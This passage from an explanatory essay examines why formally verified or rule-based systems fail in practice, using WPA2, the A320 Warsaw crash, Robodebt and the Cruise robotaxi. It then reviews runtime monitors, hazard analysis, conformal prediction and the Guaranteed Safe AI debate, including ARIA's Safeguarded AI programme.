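Both proofs remain correct, because the attacker never learns the key and the proof about the encryption covers only traffic in which no number repeats. The flaw lay in when a device installs the key, which neither proof modelled. Kutyłowski (2022), in *Security and Cryptography 2022*, likewise writes that the proofs "do not model all scenarios".

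The white paper *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that, with one common type of encryption, an attacker could decrypt any packet and insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages. The flaw put users at serious risk, but the paper isn't evidence that criminals exploited it.

Proving the same two statements more rigorously would not have exposed the flaw. Researchers later built a wider model in which an attacker can exploit repeated packet numbers, and it reproduces the attack unless the devices take countermeasures. They proved that the keys stay secret with certain countermeasures. Finding all the variants by hand had been difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, found further ways to force a key reinstallation, and concluded that preventing them was harder than expected and that formal models of the standard would help.

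### When is an aircraft on the ground?

The remaining systems had no formal proofs. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

Besides its wheel brakes, the aircraft had two other means of slowing down. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the aircraft's computers kept both locked until it was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions:

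- **Spoilers** extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or if the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots.
- **Reversers** deploy only if the shock absorbers on both sides are compressed.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kg, so an evenly balanced landing would satisfy the condition once the wheels carried a little over a fifth of the weight. But the pilots tilted the aircraft to the right because they expected a crosswind. They also came in fast, so the wings were still carrying most of the weight.

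| Distance along the runway | Event | Speed over the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 770 m | The right wheels touch down | 170 knots |
| 1,525 m | The left wheels touch down, nine seconds later | 154 knots |
| 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully extended | 148 knots |
| 1,900 m | The reversers reach full power | 132 knots |
| 2,800 m | The runway ends | 72 knots |

The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on how fast the wheels were turning. The brakes began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The pilots could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

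A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft might have stopped just in time without the delay. Between the second touchdown and the end of the runway, it slowed by about 1.9 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touchdown, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop, and it had 2,030 metres left. Any small difference could have used up that margin of about 40 metres.

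The investigators mainly blamed the crew, who landed with a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit when they could still have abandoned the landing. They named the design of the braking system as a contributing factor and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

The rule relied on an unstated assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon presses down on both sides. The computers applied the rule correctly, so proving that they did would not have changed the outcome. Checking a different property might have exposed the problem, such as "the spoilers extend within two seconds of the first wheel touching the runway". A verifier could have found a counterexample to that property, but only if its model of landings included a tilted aircraft on a wet runway. Loosening the rule also carries a risk, since a condition that is easier to meet on the ground may be easier to meet in the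 air.

Writing the rule in formal logic can be useful even without a proof. After the accident, Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* translated the operating manual's description of the brakes into diagrams with an exact logical meaning, which helped identify ambiguities and gaps in the description.

### Dividing a year's income by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, automatically searched for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's records gave a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme compared the two.

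1. Take a person's employment income for the year from the tax office's data.
2. Divide it over the fortnights of the year, normally 26.
3. For each fortnight on benefits, subtract the income the person reported.
4. If the result is positive, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to prove it, demand repayment of the benefits that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

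The rule assumes that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose Anna earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, while Ben earned $2,000 in each of the first 13 and then lost his job. Both received benefits and reported no income for the last 13 fortnights. Anna was hiding $13,000 and Ben was telling the truth. But both earned $26,000 over the year and sent in identical reports, so the scheme would accuse both of hiding $13,000. No program could have used these numbers to tell them apart, however well written it was.

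Ben could clear himself by supplying payslips, but the scheme went as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so he might have needed payslips from years earlier. Irregular earnings like his were common. Professor Whiteford points out in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work.

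Averaging was also unlawful, because the Social Security Act requires a different way of calculating income. The Federal Court judge Beach (2026) approved a settlement for the victims in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, in addition to an earlier settlement of about A$112 million. Beach also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

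A proof that the program divided by 26 correctly would have been valid for all of these debts. Starting from the Act instead of the department's rule would have been more useful, because anyone who wrote the Act's calculation as a formula would have needed the income for each fortnight and noticed that the program didn't have it. Merigoux and colleagues found the error in the French benefits calculator in a similar way.

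Government lawyers had raised the problem in 2014, before the scheme began, so officials didn't need a formula to discover it. The 2015 cabinet proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation. Outside experts might have recognised the flaw if they could have read the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make such rules and algorithms available for independent scrutiny.

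### The taxi that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the investigations that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped early because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. She was severely injured.

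Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, whether the car pulls over or stays where it is depends on factors that include whether the impact was frontal or from the side, and how severe it seemed. The taxi had hit the pedestrian with its front bumper, but its collision detector recorded a side impact. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed still.

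The rule assumed that the car could recognise what kind of collision it had been in. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body partly hid her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

The Cruise case is a less clear example than the A320 of a system that met its specification but failed in service. The technical investigation identified no hardware or software failure, and the car pulled over as its rule required for the impact it had recorded, but it had misclassified that impact. If Cruise's specification required the detector to classify every collision correctly, the system did not meet it. Koopman calls such problems "functional insufficiencies", meaning that a design is inadequate for a situation even though nothing in it is broken.

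A proof that the car pulls over after every minor side impact would have been no help, because pulling over was the dangerous action. "Never move with a person under the car" is the right requirement, but it has no formula in terms of camera images, for the same reason that "no pedestrian is missed" has none. A weaker property could use information the program already had:

if the car was tracking a pedestrian in the three seconds before a collision, it stays still until a remote operator releases it

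This property would have applied in San Francisco, where the software last recognised the pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an operator's approval before moving again. The operators connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. Cruise might have resisted such a rule because it would leave more of its cars standing in traffic, and the city had already objected to them blocking roads.

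Earlier, while the pedestrian was crossing the taxi's lane, a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone before the taxi arrived, so the taxi kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour. The prediction was correct, but she then stopped in the next lane, in front of the other car. The taxi's software predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. Even after the other car had hit her, the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

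California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Comparing the causes

In the table, "same proof" means a stronger or more careful proof of the specification that the system already had.

| Case | Formal proof? | Assumption that failed | Type of failure | Would the same proof have helped? |
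|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed systems: shim layer | Yes | Networks, disks and memory behave as the proof expects | Implementation gap and false environment assumptions | No |
| Distributed systems: specification | Yes | Every program that passes is acceptable | Specification gap | No |
| Distributed systems: tools | Yes | "Verified" means that the prover finished its work | Unsound verification | Yes |
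| WPA2 handshake | Yes | A device never restarts its packet numbers under the same key | Implementation gap | No |
| A320 in Warsaw | No | An aircraft on the runway soon presses down on both sides | Specification gap | No |
| Robodebt | No | People earn the same amount every fortnight | Specification gap | No |
| Cruise taxi | No | The car recognises what kind of collision it has had | False environment assumption | No |

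Some of these assumptions were harder to find than others. Specialists missed the flaw in WPA2 for more than a decade, and a wider formal model would have been a good way to look for it. Robodebt's flaw was simple enough to explain with an example of two imaginary workers, and lawyers had already reported it. More analysis is of little use when the people in charge disregard the result or withhold it from an investigator.

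These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often systems that meet their specification fail. The same rule worked as intended in many other A320 landings, which produced no accident reports.

### What carries over to learned models

A verified network also depends on ordinary code that reads the sensors, rescales the inputs and acts on the output. The bugs in the distributed systems suggest this code deserves as much attention as the network.

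Replacing a written rule with a learned one doesn't remove a false assumption either. A network trained on Robodebt's past decisions would learn to average people's income. A network trained on correct decisions still couldn't distinguish Anna from Ben, because it would receive the same numbers for both. If it learned that most people in their position were honest, it would clear Anna as well as Ben.

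The assumption would also be harder to notice in a neural network, which would spread it over thousands of weights, whereas anyone who read Robodebt's rule could see the division by 26.

None of these cases involves a formally verified network, and none of the accidents dates from 2025 or 2026. The verified networks in the earlier sections, including those from these two years, were prototypes, benchmarks and case studies with no documented record in service, so their lack of accidents is not evidence that they would be safe in use.

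## What narrows the gap, and can it be closed?

Most of the failures in the previous section came from unchecked assumptions. Engineers have several ways to look for such assumptions, or to limit the damage when one is false. People have long disputed whether the gap can ever be closed completely, and a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI has revived that dispute in recent years.

### A monitor and a fallback

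A runtime monitor checks a system's inputs or outputs during operation and can block or replace a decision. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for conventional control software, the monitor switches between two controllers. Zheng and colleagues recommend the design for systems with learned components. The learned controller runs unless the monitor blocks it, in which case a simpler controller with a safety proof takes over.

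The safety argument needs a set of states, R, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. In state s, the monitor accepts an action a from the learned controller only if

F(s, a) lies in R

where F again gives the next state. If the system starts in R, every accepted action leaves it in R, and so does every action of the simple controller. The system therefore stays in R whatever the learned controller proposes. Nobody has to prove anything about the network, so its size doesn't matter.

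Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the learned controller can speed the car up by at most 2 metres per second every second. By the next check, the car could have travelled about 2 metres and reached 20.2 metres per second. It would then need 20.2² / (2 × 5), or about 40.8 metres, to stop. The monitor must therefore brake if the obstacle is less than about 42.8 metres away.

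This condition is also a specification, and it can be wrong. If the brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, instead of the assumed 5, the car would hit the obstacle at about 13 metres per second. The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from a camera network that misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no distance to check.

Two of the accidents in the previous section involved mechanisms of this kind. The A320's spoiler lock was in effect a monitor that checked the wrong condition, and Cruise's fallback after a collision was to pull over.

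Decisions about people often have no safe fallback. Refusing a loan harms an applicant who would have repaid it, and stopping a benefit can leave a family without money. The usual fallback is a human examiner, who takes time and makes mistakes. Some properties also cannot be checked from a single decision. To detect that more debt has raised a score, a monitor would have to rerun the model for the same applicant with different debts. Testing debts up to $200,000 in steps of $1,000 would take about 200 extra runs and could still miss a violation between two steps.

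### The lookup table as a safety net

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) presents a version of ACAS Xu that falls back on part of the original lookup table.

1. Divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
2. For each box, try to prove that every advisory the network can give inside it is one that the table gives at some corner of the box.
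3. Store the boxes for which this fails, together with the table's entries for them.
4. In flight, look up the current situation. If it lies in a stored box, the table decides. Otherwise the network does.

The full table would give 36.8 million boxes. Damour and colleagues cut this to 304,000 by considering only level flight, with the drone at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. The incomplete verifier DeepPoly took about 15 minutes to settle the easier boxes, and two complete verifiers needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest.

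For the original networks, the list of failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. For two networks that Damour and colleagues trained, the list took up only about 4 kilobytes, or some 170 boxes. They put the whole table at 4 gigabytes, so the saving is large. The fallback also helps at short range, where errors matter most and the networks agreed with the table less often. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so the table is easy to match, but below 5,000 feet only 15% are.

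The two fixed speeds are the main weakness. Damour and colleagues consider them close to the worst case most of the time, but in the two tail chases that Bak and Tran later reported, the drone flew much slower than its fixed speed and the intruder much faster. Covering every speed in the table would take 121 times as many boxes. If the checking time grew in proportion, the 48-hour check would take about eight months, which might be acceptable for a calculation that engineers do only once.

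The network's copy of the table is also not quite exact. In 13% of the boxes, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the network may give any of those advisories anywhere in the box. Even a perfect copy would be only as safe as the table. Damour and colleagues planned to add simulations and closed-loop analysis. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops the argument for approval under the coming aviation standard. Pagetti (2023) still listed the hybrid design as a research topic.

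### Checking the assumptions during operation

A monitor can also check a proof's assumptions about the environment. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each component a contract that lists the conditions the component needs, such as sensor quality and a maximum delay. When a condition fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful result.

Bak and Tran's analysis assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A monitor could test this by predicting the intruder's next position and comparing it with the sensor reading. An intruder that flies at 1,000 feet per second and turns by 3 degrees per second is 26 feet off the predicted line after one second and 105 feet off after two. If the sensor can be wrong by 100 feet, the monitor needs about two seconds to tell a turn from a sensor error. By then any proof that relied on straight flight no longer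 applies, and the drone needs a fallback that can handle a turning intruder.

Other assumptions can't be checked with the data available. A bank has no record of money an applicant owes to a relative, and a yearly income total doesn't show how evenly the person earned it. Robodebt's officials could have monitored how many of the accused cleared themselves with payslips, but they might have ignored this warning as they ignored the legal advice.

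A monitor can check only the assumptions that someone has listed. At Warsaw, nobody had listed the assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon has weight on both main landing gear legs.

### Looking for missing requirements

Hazard analysis is a way to find requirements that are missing from the list. It starts from the accidents people want to prevent instead of from an existing rule. In one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts map which part of a system gives commands to which. For every command they then ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too early or too late. The answers for some of the earlier cases might have looked like this:

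| Command | When it is dangerous | Requirement this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the spoilers (A320) | Given too late, after a landing on one wheel | The spoilers extend within two seconds of the first wheel touching the runway |
| Pull over (Cruise taxi) | Given with a person under the car | After a collision near a pedestrian, the car waits for an operator |
| Turn right (ACAS Xu) | Given when the aircraft would otherwise have missed each other | No advisory turns a miss into a near-collision |
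| Repay your benefits (Robodebt) | Given to someone who reported their income correctly | No demand goes out without the income for each fortnight |

The table is easy to write with hindsight. Before the accidents, these rows would have been among hundreds of others, and the analysts could not have proved that the list was complete. The method helps people ask useful questions, but whether they think of a tilted landing still depends on what they know about aircraft. Someone then has to turn each requirement into a formula, which may be impossible for "a person under the car".

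Analysts can also estimate how likely components are to fail together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard calculation that if two components each fail independently once in n cases, they fail together once in n² cases. Two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would then both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. But in the Cruise accident, the pedestrian's unusual position probably made her harder to detect with both the lasers and the camera, in which case the two failures were not independent.

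### Guarantees without a formula

Where nobody can write a formula for the right answer, statistical methods can still limit how often a model is wrong. Conformal prediction is a popular one. Suppose engineers want a margin of error for the network that estimates a helicopter's takeoff weight. They weigh the helicopter before 99 flights not used in training and sort the network's errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 400 kg, the next estimate will be within 400 kg of the true weight with a probability of at least 95%.

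The reason is simple. If the next flight is interchangeable with the other 99, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, and in 95 of these ranks it is no larger than 400 kg. In general, with n flights and an accepted failure rate of α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The method doesn't depend on how the network works, so it suits networks too large to verify. Zheng and colleagues cite recent work that attaches bounds like these to the outputs of perception networks.

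Like the helicopter's accuracy requirements, the guarantee holds only on average and assumes that future flights resemble past ones. If 4% of flights start from mountain helipads and the network is wrong by 1,000 kg on all of them, the 95% guarantee can still hold. A lender has the further problem that it sees repayment outcomes only for people it lent to, so its list of errors leaves out everyone it refused.

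When a model controls an autopilot or an insulin pump, its actions change the situations it has to handle next, so its records may stop being representative as soon as it takes control. People must also judge what failure rate is acceptable, since a car can meet a precise specification of detecting 99.9% of pedestrians and still miss one in every 1,000.

### Can a proof be about the world?

None of these methods removes the need for assumptions, and some critics have argued that no method could. Brian Cantwell Smith argued in his 1985 paper that a computer acts on the world but calculates with a model of it, and that a proof covers only the model. In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its signals had bounced off the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not considered. A proof that the software met its specification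 would not have helped, because the specification didn't mention the moon.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a complete guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process, and Fetzer held that only observation can show how a physical process behaves. Supporters of verification protested that he had misrepresented their aims.

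The usual reply is that all engineering works this way. Engineers can prove only that an idealised bridge will stand, but the real one is usually close enough. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better steel presumably helped too. They add that every approach to safety, including testing, rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, but a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

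This is a good reply to the claim that proofs about models are worthless, but it doesn't show that an adequate model exists in a particular case. Bridge builders have tested their models of steel and wind against many thousands of bridges, but there is no comparable record of how pedestrians behave in front of driverless taxis.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend proofs from a program's outputs to their consequences. Their "guaranteed safe" system has three parts: a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable; and a **verifier**, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

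They rank the options for the first two parts by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models range from none (level 0), through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1) and causal models that experts have fully audited (level 3), to models proved to follow from the laws of physics (level 4). Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none (level 0) to a complete account of everything people might want in any context (level 7). The bank's rule about debt would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about a few properties. The "specification networks" for recognising pedestrians would be at level 4, which allows trained components to stand for human concepts.

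A high level on one scale gives little assurance of safety without a good specification. The ten ACAS Xu properties from 2017 hold whatever the laws of motion are, which arguably puts them at level 5 for the world model, but an aircraft following the networks' advice could still fly into danger.

The framework also allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each of n steps, a system with a proof is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

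(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 per second and an encounter between aircraft lasts 60 seconds. The formula gives 99.4%, so in 10,000 encounters the proof might fail to apply in about 60. In those, the proof would no longer rule out a collision, though one would not necessarily happen. The weak point is ε, which comes from data or expert opinion rather than the proof.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety for all of them, instead of predicting what the person will do. For ACAS Xu, the verifier could allow the intruder to turn in any direction at up to 3 degrees per second. This assumption would be true far more often than "the intruder flies straight", but the safety property might then be impossible to prove, because a fast intruder can sometimes hit a slow drone whatever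 the drone does.

### Objections from Mars and from biology

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and names Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

One of Dickson's examples is the Mars rover Perseverance. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain design errors in the landing computer, and the landing succeeded. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Even perfect verification of the software would leave the other four-fifths, though a method that cut the failure rate from 50% to 40% would still be well worth having.

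The objection from biology is more serious. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a DNA synthesis machine could come with a guarantee that the risk from any sequence it produces stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The data for simulating a whole body would also be missing. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

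A cautious model could avoid the simulation, for example by allowing the machine to make only sequences on an approved list. It would be easy to prove that the machine followed this rule, but researchers who needed a new sequence couldn't use it. A machine that rejected only sequences resembling known pathogens would be more useful, but the guarantee would not cover a pathogen unlike any known one. A defender of Guaranteed Safe AI must show that some model between these two is both safe and useful.

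Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine they are buying is the one the proof describes, which is another instance of the implementation gap. He expected AI to help more with proving than with building models of the world, and the ease of producing proofs in 2026 fits that prediction.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, launched it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Part of the money was meant for training specialised AI systems to build the models and proofs.

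In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped this part because it expected ordinary AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. It moved the £18 million to software tools. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of applications involving physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. Earlier projects, including one on medicine supply chains, will run to their planned end, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows that some of the mathematical work continues.

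Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out the new plan and gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, and an international agreement to use powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. Neither reason is an admission that the critics were right about modelling the world. But cybersecurity is a field where their objections matter least, because much of the relevant "world" is itself software. It also has a good precedent in an earlier US military programme, where verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

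Ammann still hopes to reach energy grids and medical devices, and describes a design for them that, much like Simplex, combines a main controller with a monitor and a backup. The programme is due to end in 2027, and a further funding call that year is undecided. The programme may therefore produce little evidence on whether anyone can model the physical and social world well enough.

### A theorem about uncertifiable decisions

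*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) argues that complete verification is impossible in principle. It treats a single decision as a string of bits, x, that records the input, the output and the policy that applies. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is much lower than that of a million random digits.

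Hasan assumes that compliant decisions are common: for infinitely many lengths m, at least a fixed share of all strings of m bits comply. There are too few short programs to print all of these, so some compliant decisions must be very complex. Hasan then considers any sound verifier whose proofs a computer can list one after another, and shows that above some threshold n it can never prove the statement

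P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the verifier can prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000.
2. Write a program that goes through all the verifier's proofs until it finds one, and then prints the x in it.
3. This program needs to contain only the verifier, the search procedure and the number n, which takes 20 bits. Say it comes to 10,000 bits in all.
4. A program of 10,000 bits has now printed a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which is impossible.

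The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's stronger conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. The verifier can't prove the combined statement "x complies and K(x) > n" because it can't prove "K(x) > n". Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that "K(x) > n" is unprovable on its own once n is large enough, and adding "x complies" can't make it provable. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. Suppose the policy requires scores between 300 and 850, and an applicant's file contains a million random digits. The record is extremely complex, but a program can still read the score of 700 and confirm that it complies.

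More generally, if a program can confirm compliance whenever a decision complies, a fixed verifier with basic arithmetic can certify every compliant decision, however complex. Limits appear when no program can do this. For example, a policy might require that any software an AI writes never crashes, however long it runs. No verifier can confirm every case where this is true. This limit follows from results that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing published in the 1930s and does not depend on complexity.

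Hasan recommends that each decision come with a certificate that a checker can confirm. This is sensible, but the checker is also a fixed verifier, so the stronger conclusion, if true, would apply to certificates too. The theorem doesn't rule out certificates, because they have to establish only P(x), and it sets no limit on proving that. Proofs about whole regions are possible for the same reason. The four-case proof in the second section covers every applicant, including those whose income has a million random decimal places.

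### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI concerns what the word "guarantee" should mean. Some of the boldest claims Dickson criticizes come from a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which presents proofs as the only route to controllable AI. Both later co-signed the 2024 proposal, which accepts probability bounds as well as proofs and asks for monitoring of the world model during operation. The guarantee is conditional on that model, and monitoring tests whether the condition still holds. Monitoring is therefore compatible with a guarantee, contrary to a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who objects that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

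Both sides also accept that a proof covers a model and that the specification needs human scrutiny. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. Ammann and Dickson both treat how outsiders can know that a proof concerns the system they are using as an open problem. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

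They actually disagree about whether people can build models that are broad enough to be true and narrow enough to prove something useful. The commenter calls the idea "risible", while Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such models are possible because any AI that reliably carries out complicated plans must have a good model of the world. That argument is incomplete, because a model can be good enough to act on without being good enough to support a proof. For example, a person can plan a drive across a city without being able to prove that no child will run into the road.

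Whether the gap can be closed, and how, probably depends on the field. A few equations give a usable model of two aircraft in level flight, and the open question is how to allow for an intruder that turns. By contrast, nobody has a starting model for a new virus in a human body.
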